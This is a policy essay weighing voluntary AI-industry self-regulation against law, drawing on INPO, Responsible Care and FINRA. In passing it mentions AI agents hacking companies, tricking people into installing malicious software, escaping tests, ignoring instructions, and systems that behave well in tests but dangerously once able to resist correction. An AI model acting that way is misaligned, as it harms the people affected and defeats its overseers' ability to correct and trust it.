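The least controversial premise is moral. Companies are responsible for the safety of what they build whether or not governments act, just as the owner of a dam should inspect it even if no government inspector ever visits. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on AI ethics, argues that governments have a duty of care and commit the worse offence if they neglect it. Even if she is right, companies would still be responsible for their own conduct.

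It is less clear how much a company must give up. Cutting a test environment off from the internet requires little sacrifice and reduces the risk whatever rivals do. Slowing research requires a much larger one, and much of the benefit depends on what rivals do. In the two-developer game, one developer's pacing barely reduced the risk when the other raced. A company therefore has a strong duty to contain its own models, a much weaker one to slow down alone, and good reason to seek an agreement with its rivals.

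### The race to the top

Amodei thinks voluntary action works mainly because of what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition pushes the others to copy it. He doesn't use the term to mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

In his November essay, Amodei described how this happens in recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few do, he wrote, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compared the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it.

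Anthropic agreed to host outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators, and within hours Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Amodei, Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

But Altman did not respond to Amodei's essay by limiting the speed of OpenAI's research. Slowing down may lose a company customers, whereas hosting a few evaluators only takes some office space and causes some embarrassment. Recruits can also easily find out whether a company has evaluators, but not how hard it is working on faster training methods. The race to the top probably works best for practices that are easy to adopt and easy to see. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models is a harder test because it takes up development time. If OpenAI and Google adopted a similar wait without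 a law, Amodei's theory would look considerably stronger.

Amodei admits that the strategy also accelerates the whole field. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, so Anthropic must keep building stronger models to set an example, but those models give its rivals a reason to hurry. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead to keep to its mission. But he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved without Anthropic.

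### Stopgap, trial or substitute

People who favour self-regulation can mean different things by it. Suppose the frontier companies agree to let outsiders test every new model before release. They might intend the agreement as a stopgap until a law replaces it, as a trial to show legislators which tests are worth making compulsory, or as a permanent substitute for law.

Self-regulation is easiest to justify as a stopgap, because its supporters need only show that the law is late. Treating it as a trial also requires companies to publish what they learn, including the failures. Supporters of self-regulation as a permanent substitute have to show that voluntary rules will work better than law indefinitely, even after a company runs short of money or a less careful chief executive takes over.

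Amodei's plan is partly a stopgap and partly a trial. Anthropic voluntarily accepted embedded evaluators, and he asked governments to make the other frontier companies do the same. In November he set out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards following them, which he hopes to formalise over time.

Hassabis proposed something closer to a trial run for mandatory rules. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan for a standards body like FINRA, the private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under a federal agency's oversight. Laboratories would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later be required to. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach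 to AI governance*, had set out Google's milder official proposal a few weeks earlier. It also suggested an industry-backed body overseen by the federal government, but the body's audits would be voluntary.

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and would support state laws until Congress acted.

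President Trump's policy comes closest to making company self-regulation a permanent substitute for government regulation. He opposes robust regulation, and he announced a "morally binding" accord under which companies promise to keep their models under control and work with independent auditors. In *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters*, Adjei, a cybersecurity specialist, points out that the companies will appoint those auditors and their own boards will review the findings, but still considers the accord better than nothing.

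Zuckerberg seems to want even less. He argues that laboratories already have strong natural incentives to be careful, and if they do, joint rules would add little. Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, mentions reports that Zuckerberg had also pushed back on a FINRA-style body. Sinha's point about customers applies here too, because their choices do little to protect outsiders.

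Clegg, who no longer speaks for Meta, told the same conference audience that companies could not go on "marking your own homework for the next 10, 20 years". Taken literally, this rules out self-regulation only as a permanent substitute for government rules, but he also said that leaving laboratories to act voluntarily was "not going to work". Although he finds the warnings of catastrophe overblown, he called for binding basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody. He did not think these had to include testing before release.

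Voluntary measures meant as a stopgap can also become permanent without anyone choosing this. If a bill fails and companies continue their voluntary tests, the tests become a substitute for the law, even if the companies meant them to be temporary. Companies could make this less likely by saying what law they want to replace their promises, and by publishing their test results in enough detail for legislators to use.

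### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Knowing a hazard well doesn't give a company the right to decide how much of it other people must bear. An engineer may know the chance of a leak at a chemical plant better than anyone, but the neighbours should still have a say in whether they live beside it. Ramos objects to both Amodei's and Hassabis's plans on these grounds, arguing that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society should accept. She also expects the body Hassabis proposes to give companies too much influence over how it is run, funded and organised.

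Some people inside the companies agree with much of this. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. In Mint's *AI needs brake pedal*, he compares AI with the early oil industry. He said regulation gave people confidence in oil and meant they "didn't have to worry about the personalities of the people leading the companies".

One answer is that nobody needs permission to be more careful. A driver, for example, can slow down without asking the other people on the road. On this view, a company's lack of authority is a reason to hold back a dangerous model rather than release it.

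This answer works well for a company that tightens its own tests. It is less convincing for a joint slowdown, because delay harms people too. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay, and they have no more say in the decision than the people at risk from AI. A joint body that declares a model safe enough also decides how much risk remains for everyone. The objection is therefore weak against one company's caution, stronger against an industry body with power over every model, and strongest against an arrangement meant to last forever.

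Ramos would prefer the US government to call for the slowdown, which she thinks would remove the suspicion that the companies are acting in their own interest. She also thinks governments should use the slowdown to hire experts and build an independent regulator. This would be better than self-regulation, but it needs a willing government. Ramos points out that Trump rejected the need for AI regulation hours after the executives' call.

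Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, is harsher. He thinks Amodei is sincere but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic is still preparing to sell shares to the public. In his view, every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and the company will revise any part that hinders it. He also writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That is not quite fair, because Amodei has asked governments to impose compulsory rules.

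Karpf's argument is stronger for the period before any such law exists. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator invited by Anthropic has only as much power as Anthropic allows.

### Money and trust

Gates takes the danger as seriously as Amodei does but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about voluntary action. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he said in an interview with The New York Times. "No, thanks!" In the same interview, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said that people who understand AI are very worried in private but keep quiet because colleagues warn them that such talk could hurt "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise".

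Gates also told GeekWire that people in AI had for years named moments when they would stop and think hard, such as when a model made it easier to build a bioweapon or when its developers lost control of it. He thinks the industry is now crossing all of these thresholds, and it hasn't stopped. He criticised the US government's voluntary testing programme, saying "the whole thing seems so empty to me", and asked what threshold the testers were looking for and what anyone would do if a model crossed it.

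A voluntary scheme could meet part of this criticism if companies published a threshold in advance and said what they would do on reaching it. It is harder to make them keep the promise when a rival is about to overtake them. Adjei writes that "when commercial pressure meets a voluntary promise, the promise doesn't always win".

Gates's own evidence leaves some room for joint self-regulation. He said most people he talks to in the industry tell him they might slow down if everybody else did. Their private remarks can't show whether they mean it. If they do, they are in the middle range of the two-developer game, and good monitoring might be enough. If they would secretly carry on while their rivals slowed, an agreement would need penalties, and companies have difficulty punishing one another.

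A company's ownership may also affect how long it can resist commercial pressure. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, suggests that altruistic self-regulation might last in a private firm whose few owners are willing to sacrifice returns for the public good. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public's interests against shareholders' profits. But once it sells shares widely, many of its owners will be people who invested for the returns.

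Public trust is also low. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, say that many Americans do not trust AI and that only legislation can restore their trust. Clegg described an "almost pitchfork rebellion", most visible in the many American data centre projects that developers have cancelled. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of American adults held that view and 8 per cent said development was too slow.

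The poll is only indirect evidence about self-policing, because a person who thinks AI is moving too fast might still trust a company that offered to slow down. But it suggests that many people would welcome a slower pace and would want proof that it was real. Their distrust may even be useful, because company promises that voters don't believe are less likely to persuade them that a law is unnecessary.

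### How voluntary rules can forestall a law

Lenox describes the threat of government regulation as the most obvious pressure on an industry to regulate itself. This is a problem for anyone who wants companies to act first, because companies that behave well for fear of a law may persuade people that no law is needed. Adopting voluntary rules that make binding law less likely or weaker is called forestalling.

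Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this process in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. If people lobby, the political process produces a binding standard; otherwise, the voluntary rules remain. Companies can work out in advance how much restraint will keep the public from lobbying.

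Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4. If the companies do nothing, people campaign because they gain 6 overall. If the companies voluntarily provide safety worth slightly more than 6, people do better by not campaigning. The companies avoid the rest of the cost of the law, and the public is no worse off.

How much safety the companies offer depends on the cost of campaigning for a law. Suppose the law is worth 10. If a campaign costs 1, the companies must provide safety worth 9 to prevent it. If it costs 8, safety worth 2 is enough. If it costs 12, nobody will campaign, and fear of a law gives the companies no reason to do anything.

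The companies in Maxwell and colleagues' model keep the public out of politics by treating it better. Their restraint would leave people better off even if the public campaigned anyway. By contrast, a business usually keeps out a competitor by threatening it with losses, as a supermarket might do by threatening a price war against a new shop.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, since people who already belong to a group can organise more easily. They found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew, as the model predicts.

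The finding is good evidence that companies respond to political pressure, but weaker evidence about their motives. Places where more people join conservation groups may also have stricter local officials, or workers and customers who care more about pollution. A fall in emissions also doesn't show whether the companies prevented a law, or whether the law would have cut emissions further.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes change the minds of people who press for environmental rules. They ran experiments to measure how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies restrained themselves through these programmes. Audubon, an American bird conservation society, helped them reach the activists.

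Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The response of activists and officials is more worrying than that of voters, because they might have been expected to see through the tactic. Malhotra later told Stanford GSB (2019), the university's business school, that companies try to signal that they are solving the problem themselves so that citizens, activists and politicians see no need for onerous rules.

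The experiments are a limited guide to AI. People in a study hear about a programme once, while in real politics opponents would spend months attacking it. Environmental rules also rarely address a danger that voters think might kill them.

Another pair of studies found that corporate action can have the opposite effect. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that public support for legislation could rise when companies announced changes to their practices, depending on people's political views. People may take a company's decision as evidence that a problem is real and practical to fix.

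The two results may be compatible, because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler studied support for making the companies' own practices compulsory, while Malhotra and colleagues studied support for rules that went much further. If the same pattern holds for AI, Anthropic's embedded evaluators might increase support for a law that requires such evaluators at all AI companies, and reduce support for a law that stops companies from training dangerous models. This would suit people who see self-regulation as a trial of modest rules, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who thinks only a pause is enough.

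Broad participation creates a similar conflict, because a joint slowdown works better if every developer joins, but voluntary programmes also did most to weaken support for stricter law when everyone joined. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that in December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary commitments on responsible AI. A politician who wants to avoid legislating could point to that list more easily than to a promise by Anthropic alone.

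### When forestalling leaves the public better or worse off

Forestalling a law with voluntary rules isn't always bad, because a law takes time to write and money to enforce, and voluntary rules can avoid some of that expense. In the invented example, the public spends 4 on campaigning to get a law worth 10, so voluntary rules that provide safety worth 6 without a campaign are just as good. The table changes one assumption at a time.

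| Situation | Net gain from the law | Gain from voluntary rules | Effect of relying on the voluntary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules deliver all they promise | 6 | 6 | No loss |
| The rules look worth 6 but deliver 2 | 6 | 2 | Loss of 4 |
| The companies cut the rules to 3 once interest in a law fades | 6 | 3 in the end | Loss of 3 |
| People abroad would benefit from the law without campaigning for it | 10 | 6 | Loss of 4 for them |
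| No law could have passed, and companies offer 2 to attract recruits | 0 | 2 | Gain of 2 |

AI could easily be one of the cases unfavourable to self-regulation. Outsiders struggle to judge whether a safety test is rigorous, so a weak one may look strong. An AI company can quickly drop a promise about research speed, whereas a factory that has installed a pollution filter has little reason to remove it. Most of the people exposed to an American model live outside the United States and can't vote for the politicians who would regulate it.

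Delay may be the largest drawback of self-regulation. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model companies, activists and a regulator over time, and find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A year's delay in banning plastic bags means another year of litter, but if Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months is correct, a year's delay in regulating AI might last through the whole period when the law was most needed.

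Egorov and Harstad also find that who benefits from self-regulation depends on whether a public regulator is active. Without an active regulator, a company restrains itself to avoid or end a boycott, which helps activists and harms the company. When a regulator is active, the company restrains itself to prevent public regulation, which helps the company and harms activists. Activists therefore have more reason to welcome voluntary action where a law is unlikely.

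Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, makes a related point about agreements in which a government offers companies publicity and modest help for meeting environmental goals. Earlier researchers had treated these agreements as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. Lyon shows that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. In that case the public loses nothing from the agreement, because the tax could not have passed.

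For most of 2026 this was a fair description of federal AI policy in the United States. The president was hostile and no bill was near a vote, so there was little prospect of a federal law for voluntary measures to forestall. The November elections made a law more likely, which gives companies more reason to offer promises in its place. A pledge that was a clear improvement in June could do harm in 2027 if it led the new Congress to wait.

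OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules, and Amodei has proposed a law stricter than any bill Anthropic had previously backed. These public statements don't fit the idea that the companies want to prevent any regulation. But a company can also forestall strict regulation by getting a weaker law, and a general request for regulation doesn't commit it to specific rules. Ramos suspects that Amodei's plan may be an attempt to preempt regulation just as pressure grows in Congress and among the public.

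Legislators can accept voluntary action without letting it replace the law. After passing binding rules, the sponsors of three state safety laws also asked the laboratories to coordinate, in a statement that the New York State Assembly published in September. They cited agents that had hacked companies and even tried to trick people into installing malicious software. A company could show good faith by adopting a limit at once and publicly supporting a specific bill that would make the limit compulsory, with penalties that apply to itself.

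## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Other industries have policed themselves while laws were missing or weak. American nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers all set up bodies that write rules for their members, and researchers have had decades to study the results. The bodies differ most in what happens to members that ignore them.

### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

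In March 1979 a minor cooling fault at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, led to a partial meltdown. Investigators blamed poor emergency training and badly designed instruments and alarms. Little radiation escaped, but the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj recounts in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent after the accident. Utilities with good safety records suffered along with the plant's owner. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined.

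The best-known account is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. From well over one hundred interviews, Rees found that safety was appalling before the accident and improved surprisingly after it, with INPO as a powerful force for change. The title describes the utilities' position, since one more bad accident anywhere might have finished them all. Federal law also requires the owners of all other reactors to help pay if a large accident exhausts a plant's own insurance, and the bill can now exceed $150 million per reactor.

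INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some members are operators and engineers on loan from other utilities. They know where a plant might cut corners, and they take good ideas back to their own utilities. The team watches the staff at work, interviews them and reviews the records. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it shows them plant by plant at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, where an executive whose plant has done badly must face the others whose businesses it endangers.

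INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor. But the utilities buy much of their accident insurance from a company they own jointly, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. INPO can also complain to a utility's directors and, as a last resort, go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that by 2000 INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

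INPO's grades did not work quickly at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. The *Peach Bottom chronology*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, quotes a December 1984 INPO evaluation that found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The reactors ran for more than two years after INPO's evaluation and stopped only by government order, in March 1987, when the NRC learned that sleeping on shift was common. INPO then strongly criticised the utility's management, and the chairman and president left in 1988. Its criticism probably carried more weight with the directors once the plant was shut and losing money.

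The NRC has not always been so firm. Lochbaum (2018) complained in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* that it treated sleeping workers at the same plant far more leniently in 2007. In 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to shut the reactor. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to the inspector general's report cited in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. A few months later, workers found a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel, which INPO's inspections had not prevented either.

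Even so, American reactors became much more reliable. Around 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, usually because equipment had failed or someone had made a mistake. By 2000 a typical reactor went a year without an automatic shutdown. Over the same period the fleet's output rose from about 56 to about 88 per cent of the maximum possible.

Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also demanded better control rooms, training and emergency plans. Engineers gained experience, some of the worst plants closed, and in the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made every unplanned shutdown more expensive. Because every utility joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare with members. Rees's interviews are good evidence that INPO changed how managers behaved, but they cannot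 show how many accidents it prevented.

### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

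Such codes typically begin this way. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that associations regulate their members only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on pollution. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and King and Lenox point out that using less office paper might have counted. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains this leniency, because it often limits how rivals may punish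 one another.

The government enforced ordinary pollution law against members and non-members of Responsible Care alike, but no agency enforced the program's codes. Since 1987 the government has also required American factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. This information was its main contribution, and King and Lenox used it to test whether Responsible Care worked.

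King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

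Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test of whether companies changed after joining or leaving. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but the test had little data because few companies joined or left. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme made members worse, and note that members may have reported their releases more carefully. Still, neither test gave any sign that membership made companies clean up faster.

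The industry's toxic releases, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half over the decade. That fall doesn't show that the trade association's programme worked, because members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry improved faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention towards the companies that had not joined. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the improvement came mainly from public pressure and greater efficiency.

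Responsible Care did better at protecting the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. This harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. A company could therefore benefit from the programme without reducing its pollution.

The evidence on accidents is more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Companies choose whether to join the programme, so a difference in accidents between members and non-members might only reflect how careful the companies already were. To separate the two effects, they used the regulatory pressure that companies faced over pollution, which affected whether they joined but should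 not have affected accidents directly. They found that taking part made accidents less likely. Members may have had more reason to take the safety codes seriously than the pollution codes, because an explosion can wreck their own plant, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the original codes with a new management system, and from 2005 every member had to have an outside body certify its system, as critics had asked. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared changes in accidents at members' plants and other plants, using 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But certifying that a company has a system for managing risks does not necessarily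 show that its plants are safe, and the outside audits that AI companies promise could have the same problem.

### Finance: FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American stockbrokers and has far more legal power than INPO or the chemical association. After the crash of 1929 and the depression that followed, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to supervise the markets. A 1938 law let associations of brokers register with the SEC and regulate their own members. The association that did so merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. Because FINRA operates under a statute and a public agency's supervision, it is an example of co-regulation.

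A firm that buys and sells securities for the public generally has to belong to FINRA, and its brokers must register and pass examinations. FINRA's examiners visit firms and review their records, and its computers search trading data for signs of manipulation. It can fine a member, suspend or bar a broker, or expel a firm, which usually ends the firm's business. In the mid-2010s it oversaw nearly 4,000 firms and about 640,000 brokers. In 2015 it imposed $95.1 million in fines and ordered members to repay customers more than $96 million.

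The SEC has to approve most changes to the rules of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, and can change the rules itself. It also inspects FINRA and hears appeals from members that FINRA has punished. If FINRA became too lenient, the SEC could therefore step in without waiting for Congress.

FINRA's fines show that it catches people, but not how much fraud it prevents, and because membership is compulsory, there are again no outside firms to compare with its members. Its most famous failure was missing the fraud of Bernard Madoff, who stole billions of dollars from investors. Madoff's brokerage was a member, but he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, over which FINRA had no authority. Neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered it before he confessed to his sons in December 2008. An AI body that examined only the models a company planned to release might similarly miss what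 the company was doing with its other models.

### How much enforcement an industry body will choose

In 2005 the economists Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty published a model of how strictly a body such as FINRA will police its members. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, explain the model and test it in a laboratory.

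In the model, a client gives money to a broker to invest. The client cannot see how the investment turned out, so a dishonest broker could report a poor result and keep the difference. The fear of being investigated and penalized can keep the broker honest, and so can a large fee for reporting a good result. If investigations are rare, clients have to rely on the fee. Brokers therefore earn more when their own association investigates less, until too many clients take their money elsewhere.

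The government cares about the clients and wants more investigations. An investigation costs the government more than it costs the association, because the association knows the business better. The association acts first, and the government then decides whether to add its own investigations.

Van Koten and Ortmann worked out one example in which an investigation costs the association 10 and the government 40. The association can investigate none, 32 per cent or 67 per cent of the suspicious cases. The table gives the gains to brokers and clients in the experiment's units.

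| Share the association investigates | Brokers' and clients' gains if the government does nothing | What the government would do | Brokers' and clients' gains after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 and 1 | Investigate 67% | 8 and 6 |
| 32% | 17 and 7 | Investigate another 32% | 10 and 9 |
| 67% | 11 and 13 | Nothing | 11 and 13 |

Left alone, the association would investigate 32 per cent, because that gives the brokers a payoff of 17. If it knows that the government will respond, investigating 32 per cent gives them only 10, and it does better to investigate 67 per cent so that the government does not step in. The clients' gain rises from 7 to 13, even though the government never investigates anybody.

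The government was still necessary even though the association did all the investigating, because the association would go back to investigating 32 per cent of cases if the government lost interest. The government's competence also matters. When Van Koten and Ortmann raised the cost of a government investigation from 40 to 55, the association needed to investigate only 54 per cent of cases to keep the government from investigating. So a government that hires more engineers could get stricter self-regulation even if those engineers rarely inspect anything.

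The laboratory test gives the model moderate support. In Prague, 168 people played either the association or the government over ten rounds, using payoff tables like the one above. By the last rounds, 50 to 60 per cent of pairs were making the choices the theory predicts. Random choices would have matched the prediction 11 per cent of the time in the basic version. Those playing the government nearly always responded sensibly, while those playing the association took longer to anticipate the government's response. The experiment shows that people can learn this strategy when they can see the payoffs, but real trade associations have to guess what the government will do.

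*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Companies were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, which fits the model, but also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to keep their promises.

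These findings are compatible if companies under direct threat promise whatever gets them out of trouble, while companies that volunteer already meant to improve. In that case, regularly inspecting the whole industry would work better than extracting a promise from a company that has just been caught. A commitment that an AI company makes days after a breach, while legislators are demanding a law, may be less reliable than one it volunteers. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

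### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

The three industries suggest five conditions that help self-regulation work.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | Stockbroking | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | A few dozen utilities | 130 to 160 companies | Thousands of firms | Fewer than in any of the others |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Partial |
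| Failures that outsiders can see | Mostly | Pollution, because of a reporting law | Some, though fraud can stay hidden | Few |
| Real sanctions | Insurance, peer pressure, referral to the NRC | Almost none | Fines and expulsion | None yet from an industry body |
| A credible public threat | The NRC can close a plant | Ordinary pollution law only | The SEC | Growing in Europe, uncertain in the United States |

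An industry does not need all five. FINRA can regulate thousands of members because they have to belong and it can put them out of business. The chemical association had a strong shared reputation and a manageable number of members, but it had hardly any sanctions, so it got little improvement on pollution from most of them.

**Having few members** makes it easier for a group to notice cheating, and there are only a few frontier AI companies. But in 1979 most nuclear utilities were also local monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to their customers. None of them would lose a customer to a faster utility, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can lose customers to each other within days. Some of their strongest competitors are also in China, out of reach of any American association, and more companies will be able to build dangerous models as training becomes cheaper.

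**Shared reputation.** Bhardwaj argues that the AI companies have become hostages of one another too, since a disaster at one could discredit them all. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also discusses what "an AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry's collective reputation. A blackout caused by an AI agent would probably discredit the whole industry, but a smaller accident might not. After Three Mile Island, a utility could not easily persuade people that its reactors were safer than others, whereas Anthropic has built much of its appeal on being more careful than its rivals. Anthropic could gain customers from an accident at another company, which gives it less reason to help that company improve.

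**AI failures are harder for outsiders to see.** When a nuclear reactor shuts down, it stops supplying electricity and the operator has to report it. King and Lenox could study chemical companies only because the law required them to report their chemical releases, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody keeps a comparable public record of AI agents that escape from tests or ignore instructions. OpenAI was slow to notice even the attack on Hugging Face, and an escape that hurts nobody outside the company may never become known. Reporting requirements in Europe and California only partly fill this gap.

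An AI association could expel a member, but that would be a real sanction only if membership were valuable. Nuclear utilities need INPO membership to get their insurance, and brokers need FINRA membership to trade. An AI company that left a voluntary body would lose some goodwill but keep its customers, chips and staff.

Under Trout's proposal, the law would make frontier developers insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, ideally through one specialised insurer that they owned together. Like the utilities' insurer, it could charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires one. It would help less with the worst risks, because no insurer could pay for the end of civilisation or charge a premium that fully reflected it.

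King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" should impose the sanctions, since rivals have legal and commercial reasons not to. The outsiders would have to understand the technology well enough to judge a company's work, and few people with that knowledge are independent of the industry.

The threat of government action against AI companies is becoming credible in Europe now that the Commission can enforce the AI Act. In the United States it depends on what the next Congress and the president do, because California's fines are too small to deter a frontier company. Bhardwaj, who favours private regulation, thinks it works only within a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. The Peach Bottom case supports his view, because INPO had money, expertise and the attention of every chief executive in the industry, and still needed an agency that could shut down the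 reactors.

### When the first failure might be the last

All of these bodies appeared after a disaster, whether a meltdown, a poisoned city or a market crash. AI companies may not get the chance to learn from a disaster, because the first major one could be a permanent loss of control over AI.

INPO also learned from frequent small failures. Around 70 American reactors each shut down about seven times a year, which gave the industry roughly 500 chances a year to find out what was going wrong without anybody getting hurt. AI companies could learn from the break-ins of 2026 in the same way if they reported them fully and studied them together. That would help most if the worst accident resembled the small ones. A system that behaved well in tests and dangerously only once it could resist correction would give few useful warnings.

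A partial success is also worth less when the harm cannot be undone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year and self-regulation halves it. If the disasters are chemical leaks, halving their number would be a fine achievement. If the disaster is an existential catastrophe, the chance of one within 20 years falls from 33 per cent to 18 per cent. This is a large improvement, but few people would choose to accept the remaining risk.

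INPO's improvements also took most of two decades, and the chemical industry did not require outside certification until 16 years after it adopted Responsible Care. Amodei's botnet warning covered only the next 6 to 12 months. A new AI body would therefore need powers to inspect and penalise its members from its first day. Neither INPO nor Responsible Care had these powers from the start, and FINRA has them only because Congress wrote them into law.

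## Company pledges and safety policies, and whether they are kept

No AI industry body can yet inspect or penalise its members. How a frontier developer handles a dangerous model depends partly on European and Californian law, but mostly on its own safety policy and on promises it made alongside its rivals.

### How a safety policy works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. All three policies have the same basic design. The company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards, or a halt, once a model reaches a set threshold.

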